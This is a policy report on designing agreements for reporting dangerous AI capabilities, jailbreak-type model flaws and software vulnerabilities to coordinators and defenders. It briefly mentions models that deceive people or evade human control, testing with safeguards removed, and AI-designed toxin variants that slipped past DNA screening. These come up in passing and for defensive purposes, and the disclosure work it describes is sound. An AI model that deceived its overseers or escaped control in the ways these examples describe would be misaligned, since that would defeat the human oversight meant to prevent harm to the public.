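# Information-sharing agreements for reporting dual-use AI capabilities and vulnerabilities

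## Who shares what, and why an agreement is needed

People who build or test advanced AI models sometimes discover that a model can do something dangerous, or that it has a weakness an attacker could exploit. An information-sharing agreement sets out in writing, in advance, whom they tell, what the recipients may do with the information and how long everyone keeps it private. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers have long told software makers about vulnerabilities before telling the public. The US Department of Homeland Security already uses a contract of this type, the information sharing and access agreement (ISAA), for regular exchanges with other agencies and private bodies.

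The same facts can help both defenders and attackers. Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of power stations. Grid operators need to know so they can find and fix the weak points, but a criminal or hostile state that hears the news learns which model is worth stealing. Publishing at once lets attackers act while operators are still working out what to repair, whereas saying nothing leaves operators exposed to anyone else who makes the same discovery. The tester needs to reach a particular group of people early, but often does not know who they are.

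### Capabilities, model flaws and software vulnerabilities

Who can act on a finding depends on what the tester found. A *dual-use capability* is something an AI model can do that could cause serious harm and may also help defence. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* (2025) describes an example from biology. Companies that make DNA to order generally screen each order by comparing it with a database of dangerous sequences. Microsoft's scientists used open-source protein-design tools to generate thousands of versions of a toxin, changing its amino acid sequence while keeping its structure, and potentially its function, the same. They worked entirely in computer simulation, so they did not show that the redesigned proteins were poisonous, but most of them might have passed the screening.

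A *model flaw* is a weakness in an AI system itself, such as poisoned training data or a jailbreak (a way past the model's safeguards). According to Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5, in June 2026 over a jailbreak that Anthropic maintained was narrow and did not work universally.

A *software vulnerability* is a weakness in ordinary software, and an AI model may find it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of zero-days (vulnerabilities with no fix yet) across major operating systems and web browsers, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026).

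One model can give rise to all of these. Mythos's skill at finding vulnerabilities is a dual-use capability, each hole it finds in a browser is a software vulnerability, and a trick that unlocks the skill in a safeguarded version is a model flaw. The distinction still matters to drafters because the remedies differ. A software vulnerability is in a specific piece of code, and the company that wrote it prepares a patch. Once users install the patch, the details lose most of their value to an attacker.

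A capability often has no such remedy. A developer can restrict or withdraw its own model, but this helps only while it controls the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and nobody else has built an equally capable model. The protein-design tools were open source, so no company could recall them. Keeping a model closed only buys time, because the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) points out. Defenders therefore have to put safeguards in place outside the model.

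Microsoft's team worked discreetly with outside partners for ten months on a patch for the screening software, which went to DNA synthesis companies around the world. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in October 2025, showed that updated software can flag dangerous proteins even after a design tool has altered their sequences. The design tools themselves did not change. This case was fairly easy for defenders because everyone who orders DNA from a screening company passes through the same checkpoint. There is no obvious equivalent for other capabilities, such as large-scale deception.

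Model flaws sit somewhere between these cases, because some have a clean technical fix and some do not. Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, makes this the main distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It follows cybersecurity norms and gives the developer advance notice when a flaw is widely agreed to be undesirable, could soon give malicious actors meaningful help, and has a specific, feasible fix. Universal jailbreaks fall in this class. Most other problems with model behaviour go into a separate class of behavioural flaws. This is sensible, since keeping a flaw secret achieves little if nobody can use the time to fix it. One flaw may also affect several companies' models, and Longpre and Appel (2025) complain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers often tell only one of the affected developers.

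### Finders, coordinators and defenders

Cybersecurity handles the timing problem through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the practice of privately telling those who can fix a vulnerability before it becomes public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has run such disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. A researcher reports the vulnerability to the software's maker, or to a coordinator if the maker does not respond or if many makers are involved. The recipient checks the report and ranks it against others. The maker develops and tests a fix, the parties publish the vulnerability and the fix, and users install the fix. Until publication, the parties usually observe an embargo, an agreed period in which they may act on the report but not publish it. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces the process to two questions that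 every participant keeps asking: what they should do with the knowledge, and who else needs to know and when. The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. CERT/CC acknowledges that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join and as the embargo lengthens.

O'Brien and colleagues adapt this practice to AI and simplify it to three roles. The *finder* is whoever first identifies the capability, flaw or vulnerability: a developer's own staff, a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The *coordinator*, which official texts also call a clearinghouse, receives reports, sorts them by urgency and passes them on. A *defender* is an agency, company or other body that can reduce the harm. For a biological capability, the defenders might be the Department of Health and Human Services and the DNA synthesis companies. For a model that may escape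 human control, the developer is probably the only party able to act fast enough. An organisation can fill more than one role. For example, a developer that finds a capability in its own model and restricts access is both finder and defender.

In ordinary software disclosure, the software's maker is clearly responsible for writing the fix, but no one has exactly that role in this scheme. Defenders vary by capability, and many have never dealt with an AI company. Working out which federal office to tell about a pathogen-design tool is much harder than looking up who makes a web browser, so the coordinator matters more here than in software disclosure.

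### The 2024 proposal

The fullest design for such a system is still the one that O'Brien and colleagues published in June 2024. They drew up a provisional list of gaps and remedies from desk research, then put it to 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks, evaluators and universities. Seven took part in an initial workshop, after which the team switched to individual interviews, which suited busy officials better. The team revised the design as interviewees criticised it, and the final list of gaps differs substantially from the first. The result is informed judgement about a system that nobody had yet run, and it covers only US companies, US law and the US government.

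Reporting is meant to give defenders as much time as possible between the discovery of a capability and the moment outsiders can exploit it. O'Brien and colleagues reason that this time lasts only while malicious actors either do not know the capability is available or cannot get access to a model that has it. Leaks, espionage or a careless social media post can reveal the capability, while theft of model weights, premature open release and, eventually, rival developers can provide access. Secure, sequenced reporting mainly protects secrecy, which is why so much of the design concerns the order in which people are told.

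They illustrate the logic with a hypothetical case. A developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure on its own. The developer tells the government coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA verifies the result, the developer tightens security around the model, and they use the model to find holes for operators to patch. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little. If the rival model had arrived after two months, operators would have been much less protected, even if the reporting had worked just as well.

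O'Brien and colleagues recommended that Congress appoint a coordinator inside government and require developers of the most advanced models to report to it. Working groups of defenders, one for each area of risk and each with a lead agency, would handle the serious reports. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that an office of 15 people with about $8 million a year could process 100 to 1,000 reports annually, most of them initially from five to ten companies. An appendix describes voluntary agreements such as ISAAs as a fallback if Congress did not act.

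The proposal responds to four gaps. The *evaluation gap* is the lack of reliable tests for dangerous capabilities and of agreement on which capabilities count. Interviewees added that a test built for one company's model may not transfer to another's. O'Brien and colleagues leave this gap aside and assume that tests exist and will improve. The *reporting gap* is that finders have reasons to keep quiet. The *coordination gap* was that no federal body had the mandate and staff to distribute reports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security received some results from developers, but under a legal authority that the government had historically used for limited surveys of the defence industry, and the bureau was poorly placed to share them widely with other agencies. The *defence gap* was that no agency was clearly responsible for certain risks, particularly newer ones such as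 deceptive or autonomous models.

Several of these premises have since changed. The bureau received its reports under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to share test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, who also co-wrote the proposal, had warned in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (2024) that the next administration or the courts might remove the requirement, and they named ISAAs among the alternatives. Without the federal requirement, the appendix has become the more practical part of the proposal.

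The same memo presents the system as a precaution to set up early. Its assessment that the models of mid-2024 gave no immediate cause for concern is out of date. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) now describes advanced models as able to find unknown vulnerabilities, produce working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input.

Government has meanwhile closed part of the coordination gap. Executive Order 14409, issued in June and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, since named Gold Eagle, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The evaluation gap has narrowed too. By May 2026 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reviewing some models under voluntary agreements with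 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026). The June order added a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It also bars interpreting the scheme as a licensing requirement. Outsiders will find the scheme hard to judge because the White House does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* (2026).

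Nearly all of these new arrangements concern cyber risk. There is now a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but someone who finds a biological capability in a model is not much better off than in 2024. Hersman expects this imbalance to matter soon because she thinks arrangements tailored to cyber threats will not suit the more sensitive kinds of misuse that are coming.

### Sharing, incident reporting and incident response

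Much of the public argument about these schemes fails to distinguish between activities that need different rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, tried to separate them in a May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The table follows that brief.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
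|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, usually ahead of any particular event | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several ways at once | One way, typically from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Parties | Developers, researchers, governments, civil society | The reporting company and a regulator or oversight body | The developer's own technical, legal and security teams, affected parties and outside specialists |

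Information sharing depends on trust and is usually voluntary. Incident reporting is generally required by a law, regulation or order once an event meets a defined threshold. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can accidentally trigger a duty to report. Its members would prefer fewer such duties, but the argument about incentives is still sound.

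A capability report, the structured notice that a model has shown a dual-use capability, only partly fits any one category of information sharing. Like an incident report, it follows a specific event (a test result) and travels mainly from one party to another. But the finder sends it before any harm has occurred, which Kraprayoon and colleagues see as its whole appeal, since incident reporting cannot prevent the first incident. A drafter who copies an incident-reporting form will therefore ask for facts that do not exist yet, such as the damage done. Copying an open-ended sharing arrangement may leave the agreement with no deadline and nobody obliged to act.

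### Why finders stay silent

The first concern O'Brien and colleagues list for AI companies is leaks. A developer may trust its own security but not anyone else's. If a report leaked, the company could lose intellectual property, and the account of what its model can do could damage its reputation. The concern about trade secrets is greater between competitors, because a description of how testers elicited a capability may reveal how the company trained the model. In 2024, firms were also unsure whether exchanging test results would break antitrust law.

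Finders also risk incriminating themselves. If a model infers classified facts about nuclear weapons, the person who typed the prompt may face penalties under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, though O'Brien and colleagues concede that the legal questions are novel. Verifying a finding can also be illegal, since confirming that a model has correctly designed a controlled substance may mean making the substance. Many employees and contracted evaluators had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no whistleblower protection if they went to the government. Longpre and Appel find that independent researchers also lack legal protection for testing AI systems, and that many do not report what they discover.

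Nobody knows how many warnings have gone unreported this way, because a finder who stays silent leaves no record. The evidence is testimony, and some of it comes from companies with an interest in lighter regulation. It is more credible because independent researchers, whose interests often conflict with the companies', also describe findings going unreported.

Some finders are willing to report but do not know whom to tell. In 2024 the federal government had no clear place to receive voluntary reports about AI capabilities. Kraprayoon and colleagues feared that a researcher in that position might publish the details of a dangerous cyber capability online. Even parties who know each other well can lack a procedure. Hersman calls the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models a "pickup game", in which officials and the company had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went. They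 took 18 days to reach an agreement and restore access.

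## Choosing the form of agreement

The drafter first decides what kind of document to write. A federal agency, a large AI company, a rural water utility and a student who has found a jailbreak cannot easily sign the same contract, and a form that suits one may be useless to another.

### Six legal forms

When deciding whether to enforce a document, whatever its title, courts in the United States look for definite promises, something of value from each side, an intention to create legal obligations and a signatory with authority to commit the organisation. A memorandum of understanding usually fails this test because the parties write it to record a plan. But a memorandum full of firm mutual promises may be a contract, and the parties to a document called an "agreement" can state in it that it gives them no legal rights.

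The table compares the main options. The setup times are rough estimates because there are no good data on them.

| Form | Who can sign | Would a court enforce it? | Time to set up | How others join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and access agreement (ISAA) | Usually Homeland Security and another agency or an outside body | Depends on the wording; between federal agencies, in practice no | Weeks to months | A new agreement, or a signature if the text allows it |
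| Memorandum of understanding | Anyone | Usually not | Days to weeks | Signature or amendment |
| Cooperative research agreement | A federal laboratory and outside partners | Generally yes | Months | Amendment or a separate agreement |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Anyone | Usually yes | Days | A separate agreement or a short joining form |
| Membership agreement | Organisations that the body admits | Usually yes, if the members wrote it as a contract | A year or so for a new scheme, weeks for a later member | Admission under the body's rules |
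| Click-through terms of use | Anyone who uses the reporting website | Usually yes, if users clearly see and accept the terms | Minutes for the user | A click |

A non-disclosure agreement is the quickest way to share information with a defender who needs it immediately, but it only obliges the recipient to keep the information confidential. It doesn't require anyone to report or fix anything, and it can even block a warning if it prevents an evaluator from going to the government. Any non-disclosure agreement in a reporting scheme should therefore state that the signatory may always report to the coordinator.

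Cooperative research agreements rest on a 1986 law that lets federal laboratories work with companies. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. These agreements suit a government tester and a developer who study a model together, but are a poor fit for a water utility that has no research to contribute and only needs to receive warnings.

Membership agreements work well among companies that deal with one another regularly, because losing access would hurt them. However, existing members decide who else hears a warning. Click-through agreements are open to independent researchers whom nobody could have identified beforehand, but the website's operator writes all the terms, and researchers can only accept them or leave. Standard terms are also a problem for federal agencies, which cannot lawfully accept some common commercial clauses, such as an unlimited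 promise to cover the other side's losses.

A working scheme will probably need several of these forms, each with the same rules for handling information. Developers and agencies could sign an ISAA, individual researchers could accept a shorter version online, and a non-disclosure agreement could cover a defender until it signs the full agreement.

### The bargain in an ISAA

O'Brien and colleagues propose the ISAA as a more structured alternative to one-off voluntary disclosures. The finder agrees to share information about dual-use capabilities that is accurate and completely documented. In return, the defender agencies give guarantees on four points:

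- They keep the information secure and confidential.
- They use it only as the agreement specifies, as far as the law allows.
- They put safeguards in place against unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the finder's competitors.
- They follow agreed procedures for requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public ask for federal records, and they list any types of information that are automatically exempt.

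The agreement would also set out what happens when someone breaks a guarantee, starting with immediate notice to the coordinator, then an investigation and repairs. To draft the agreement, the coordinator could adapt Homeland Security's existing standard ISAA.

These guarantees address the reasons finders give for staying silent. The limit on use probably matters most to a developer that expects a regulator to read its report, but it is the weakest of the four. An agency cannot promise to disregard a court order or ignore evidence of a crime, so O'Brien and colleagues apply the limit only as far as the law allows. A developer's lawyers will want to know how broad that exception is before they let anyone send a report.

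The bargain also has gaps that a drafter needs to fill. Its four guarantees restrain the recipient but do not oblige it to act on the danger, so an agency could receive a complete report, do nothing and still comply with every term.

Many defenders are private companies too, such as DNA synthesis companies and grid operators. The guarantees come from government agencies, and the third guarantee requires an agency to protect the information from outsiders, including these companies. Either the companies sign as well, or the agreement has to say when an agency may send them a shorter warning with the sensitive details removed.

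The finder's promise, if read strictly, requires a developer to document a capability completely before reporting it. This will delay early warnings, which are incomplete almost by definition. A better clause would require the finder to report accurately what it knows, mark what is uncertain and send the rest when it has it.

### What earlier agreements contain

ISAAs long predate the concern about AI models. *DHS Information Sharing and Access Agreements* (2009), written by outside advisers on the DHS Data Privacy and Integrity Advisory Committee, recommends that Homeland Security sign one whenever it shares personal data with another organisation. The paper describes what a careful ISAA should contain, not what the department's agreements did contain.

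Most of the committee's effort goes into the steps before anyone drafts the agreement. A privacy officer first writes a "threshold analysis" covering the legal authority for sharing, the exact purpose, why existing arrangements are not enough and the recipient's security. The officer also asks who at the recipient is responsible for protecting the data and how that organisation deals with violations. A review board can then approve the request, refuse it or ask for more information. The parties complete an ISAA only after the board approves the request.

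The agreement covers the purpose, limits on use, the type and sensitivity of the data, the safeguards, who may have access and how the parties will audit compliance. A named person who reports to senior management is accountable for it. The committee wants the obligations to "travel with the data" if the recipient passes it on. When an agreement expires, the recipient stops using the data and deletes it. A recipient that breaks the terms should face real consequences, including loss of access.

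Nearly all of this carries over to capability reports. The right of individuals to see and correct their own records fits least well, but it has a reasonable parallel. If an outside researcher reports a flaw in a company's model, the company should be able to correct mistakes in the report. Repeating the threshold analysis for every report would take too long, so it makes more sense for the coordinator to do it once, when a defender joins. The coordinator then already knows which recipients can store a dangerous finding safely.

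CISA's *Federal Multilateral Information Sharing Agreement* (2019) is closer to the structure an AI scheme would need. It covers cybersecurity information sharing among federal agencies, and its annex lists 36 signatories, from the National Security Agency to the Department of Education. Participants' duties depend on which of three roles they have, and these roles correspond roughly to finder, defender and coordinator.

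A "data producer" labels its information with who may see it and what they may do with it, and shares it with as few restrictions as possible. A "data consumer" stays within those limits unless the producer expressly allows more. It passes the producer's requirements on to any further recipient and consults the producer if it receives a subpoena. If asked to delete the data, it makes all reasonable efforts to do so and forwards the request to anyone with whom it shared the data. A "shared capability provider" runs the technical system, enforces the labels and logs who has accessed, changed or deleted what. It is not responsible for the accuracy of other people's data.

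Any federal department or agency can join the agreement if an authorised official signs, but it cannot exempt itself from particular clauses. A participant can withdraw without ending the agreement for the others, but the rules on protecting data still apply to it for as long as it holds another participant's information. Homeland Security makes minor corrections to the text on its own, while larger changes go to a working group that includes the seven original signatories. The agreement lasts five years unless the participants replace or extend it.

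Even if an AI company could sign this agreement, it would have good reasons not to. The agreement creates no legally enforceable rights between participants, which is tolerable between agencies of the same government but less attractive to a company handing over its secrets. By default, participants may also use the information for any authorised national security or law enforcement purpose. A researcher who got a chatbot to reveal nuclear secrets would want those uses barred by default.

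### A one-page skeleton

The outline below combines the guarantees from the 2024 proposal with the role-based duties of the federal agreement. It also requires defenders to respond and includes private defenders as full parties.

| Clause | What it provides | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parties | Developers, the coordinator, agencies and private defenders sign one text; later parties sign it without reservations | All |
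| 2. Purpose | The parties share information to reduce harm from dual-use capabilities, model flaws and software vulnerabilities | All |
| 3. Reporting | Send an accurate report when an event listed in an annex occurs, mark uncertainties and send updates | Finder |
| 4. Labels | Mark who may see each item and how they may use it | Finder, with the coordinator's help |
| 5. Routing | Acknowledge the report, rank it by urgency, send it to those who can act and tell the finder who has it | Coordinator |
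| 6. Permitted use | Use the report only to check the finding and reduce the danger, unless the law requires otherwise | Coordinator and defenders |
| 7. Security | Restrict access to named staff and keep a log | Everyone who holds the report |
| 8. Onward sharing | Obtain the finder's consent or rely on a listed exception, and bind the new recipient to the same terms | Coordinator and defenders |
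| 9. Embargo | Publish nothing before the agreed date or event | All |
| 10. Outside demands | Tell the finder about subpoenas and records requests before answering, where the law allows | Coordinator and defenders |
| 11. Response | State by a deadline whether it will act, and later report what it did | Defenders |
| 12. Breach | Tell the coordinator at once, contain the damage and help the investigation | Whoever discovers the breach |
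| 13. Deletion | Delete the report on request or at expiry, except for records the law requires it to keep | Coordinator and defenders |
| 14. Review | Check compliance every year and propose changes | Coordinator |
| 15. Exit | Leave after giving notice; clauses 6 to 10 and 13 continue to apply | All |
| 16. Legal effect | State which clauses a court can enforce and which only record intentions | All |

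Clause 16 determines how far the parties can rely on the other promises, though it is easy to leave until last. It would be sensible to make the clauses on use, security, onward sharing and deletion binding, because a finder relies on them when it sends a report. Clause 11 is harder for an agency to accept as binding, because the agency cannot commit staff or money that Congress has not provided. The 2019 agreement avoids this difficulty by committing no funds. An agency could still bind itself to answer by a deadline, even if only to say that it lacks the resources to help.

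Details that change often, such as contacts, deadlines and the list of reportable events, belong in annexes. The parties can then update them without asking every organisation's lawyers to approve the main text again.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members signed

The nearest existing equivalent between AI companies is an agreement from March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had signed it. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that those members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum had spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. These six companies already belonged to the same organisation, so a scheme that adds government agencies and utilities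 could easily take longer.

Members may share information in three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws** in advanced AI models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to such models or manipulate them, and information about who is responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern**, which could cause large-scale harm to society, for instance by helping someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

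The first category corresponds to model flaws and the third to dual-use capabilities. An ordinary software vulnerability that a model finds in someone else's product does not fit neatly into any of the three.

A company that receives information can use it only for purposes related to safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine, including testing models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. Some are broad; "safe development of models", for example, covers generating training data to close known safety gaps. But the list rules out using a rival's report simply to build a more capable product, which is what a company disclosing a new capability would fear most.

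Meserole, who runs the Forum, calls the document a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". This suggests that it is separate from the membership contract and that other companies could sign it without joining the Forum. The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

The signatories, categories and permitted uses are public, but the agreement's text is not. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. Outsiders cannot tell whether members must ever share anything, or what happens to a member that misuses another's information. The Forum's references to legal protections for intellectual property suggest that at least the confidentiality terms are binding. Sharing appears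 to be only a pledge, since the Forum consistently describes it as voluntary.

The results so far come mostly from the Frontier Model Forum. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. These results are plausible and useful, but the update doesn't give the number of reports, the time from report to fix or an example of a danger that members averted.

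There is some outside evidence that the channel works. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using it to detect Chinese competitors copying their models through adversarial distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* noted that OpenAI confirmed its part in the effort, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

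Meserole argues that copying is a safety problem because the new model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. That is a fair point, but the companies also have a commercial motive to prevent copying. US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised copying costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. A company risks little by warning its rivals about suspicious accounts that are probably targeting them too, but it risks much more by admitting that its own unreleased model can help design a pathogen. There is no public example of a member making such an admission through the Forum.

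Members can use the agreement to improve their models, but it gives them no channel for warning the hospitals, utilities or DNA synthesis companies that might have to act. The Forum is exploring exchanges with governments but takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

### Testing agreements with the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has signed a separate agreement with each developer. It signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

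These agreements let the government look for dangerous capabilities itself instead of waiting for a company to report them. Government staff test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Reducing the safeguards helps testers because a model that normally refuses to help with an attack may still be able to carry one out. By May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

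The names of the developers and the general scope of the testing are public. Participation is voluntary. The government called the 2024 versions memoranda of understanding, a form that usually records intentions. Public accounts of the 2026 versions leave it unclear whether a court could enforce any of their terms and when the centre may pass a finding to a private defender. As of May, the centre had no permanent basis in law, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose more easily than if Congress had established it.

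The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the June order's early-access scheme has become a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". The order rules out that reading, but a company that needs the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse. The unpublished details are also a practical problem for companies that did not help write them. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

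### The White House Accord

The most prominent recent document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump published the one-page text and a page of signatures on his social media platform, so the accord is easier to examine than the other two arrangements.

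The companies committed to four layers of control, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes. They monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

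All of these reports stay within the company and its auditor. None of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government, another developer or a potential victim about a dangerous capability. The Accord might increase the number of findings, since companies that look harder will probably find more, but it provides no channel for sharing them. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce common rules for reporting, although Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) cautions that they may raise antitrust concerns.

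The entire Accord is a pledge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open turning the measures into law later. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had since agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

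A public pledge can sometimes have legal consequences that a private one does not. After an earlier group of AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, the legal commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argued that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce them. The commission can act against businesses that deceive the public, which may include a company that advertises a safety practice it does not follow. The same reasoning could apply to the Accord, but the commission would have to choose to act. Its chairman is now one of the leaders of the administration's AI task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, so he would be enforcing promises his own administration negotiated.

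### One agreement or many

The US government has dealt with developers one at a time, whereas the Forum's members signed a common text. Separate agreements are manageable with five developers and one government centre, but become impractical once private defenders join. If 10 finders each signed with 40 defenders, they would need 400 agreements. If all 50 parties signed with a coordinator instead, they would need only 50. An eleventh finder would then need one new agreement rather than 40.

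A single shared agreement reduces the number of agreements needed just as much when everyone both sends and receives information. The 36 agencies in the federal agreement would otherwise have needed 630 separate agreements to cover every pair, and the Forum's six members would have needed 15.

Counting agreements somewhat exaggerates the advantage of a single shared one, because some agreements are harder to write than others. Most of the 400 could be copies of one template, and one text that 51 organisations must accept may take longer to negotiate than several that each suit two parties. The most cautious participant can also hold out for weak terms. Some subjects need special treatment under either form. A report about a biological capability, for example, may call for fewer recipients and stricter storage than one about a browser vulnerability.

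If 50 parties each sign a separate agreement with a coordinator, a finder has a contract with the coordinator but none with the defenders. If a defender leaks the finder's report, the finder may have no direct claim against it unless the defender's contract with the coordinator gives the finder one. If all 51 parties sign a single agreement instead, every defender makes its promises to every finder. Signing it need not entitle anyone to see every report, because the coordinator still decides who receives each one.

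Industry bodies can reduce the number of agreements further. Many sectors already have information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. If the 40 defenders belonged to four such centres, the coordinator would need only 14 agreements, provided each centre bound its own members to the same terms. Meserole urges policymakers to strengthen existing channels like these instead of creating new ones. He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in this recommendation, but he is probably right that organisations that already trust each other can start sooner.

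The main risk of relying on one coordinator is that every reporting route fails if the coordinator loses its funding, its legal authority or the companies' confidence. A simple precaution, used in the 2019 federal agreement, is to leave participants free to keep existing agreements and sign others. An AI scheme could use a common text for ordinary reports, annexes for the most sensitive subjects, and a few direct agreements between the developers and defenders most likely to need each other in an emergency.

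## Defining what must be reported and when

The skeleton agreement requires a finder to report when an event listed in an annex occurs, so the annex largely determines what the coordinator learns. If the list is too narrow, a company can keep dangerous findings to itself without breaching the agreement. If it is too broad, the coordinator must search for the few serious reports among hundreds of trivial ones.

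### Why the usual definition is too vague

O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of a dual-use capability from Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that President Trump has since revoked. It covers "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

- The model makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
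- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.
- It evades human control or oversight by deceiving people or hiding what it is doing.

Many of the experts interviewed independently complained that definitions like this are too vague, and this was one of their strongest points of agreement. The problem is words such as "serious", "substantially" and "powerful". Suppose a chatbot explains how to grow a bacterium more clearly than a textbook does. Two competent testers could read the same transcript and disagree about whether it substantially helps a non-expert make a weapon.

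A vague definition can lead to too many reports or too few, depending on what a company's lawyers fear most. If they fear a penalty for failing to report, they will report every doubtful result, since an unnecessary report takes the company little effort and the coordinator has to read it. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material, as a recent example of this problem. But if an agreement promises not to punish companies for what they report, and that promise covers only findings that meet the definition, a company with a borderline result may decide it is safer not to report it.

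A drafter can remove the second problem by protecting every report a finder sends in good faith, even if it meets no trigger. This will produce some unnecessary reports, but they do less damage if the first notice is short.

The definition also needs work. O'Brien and colleagues would add persuasion, manipulation, long-term planning and self-replication to the list. They also want specific thresholds for "serious risk", and suggest that a model's tendency to cause extreme harm may be worth reporting as well as its ability to do so. The broad definition can stay in the main text to explain the agreement's purpose, while the annex lists specific events. The drafter should copy out any wording taken from the 2023 order, because the parties could dispute whether a clause that only refers to a revoked order still has any meaning.

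### A fixed test threshold

The simplest trigger is a score on an evaluation, which is a standard test of what a model can do:

> The Finder shall send a report if a model completes 3 or more of the 10 exercises in Annex B without human help. The Finder shall give the model at least 20 attempts at each exercise, with the tools listed in Annex B and without safeguards that make it refuse.

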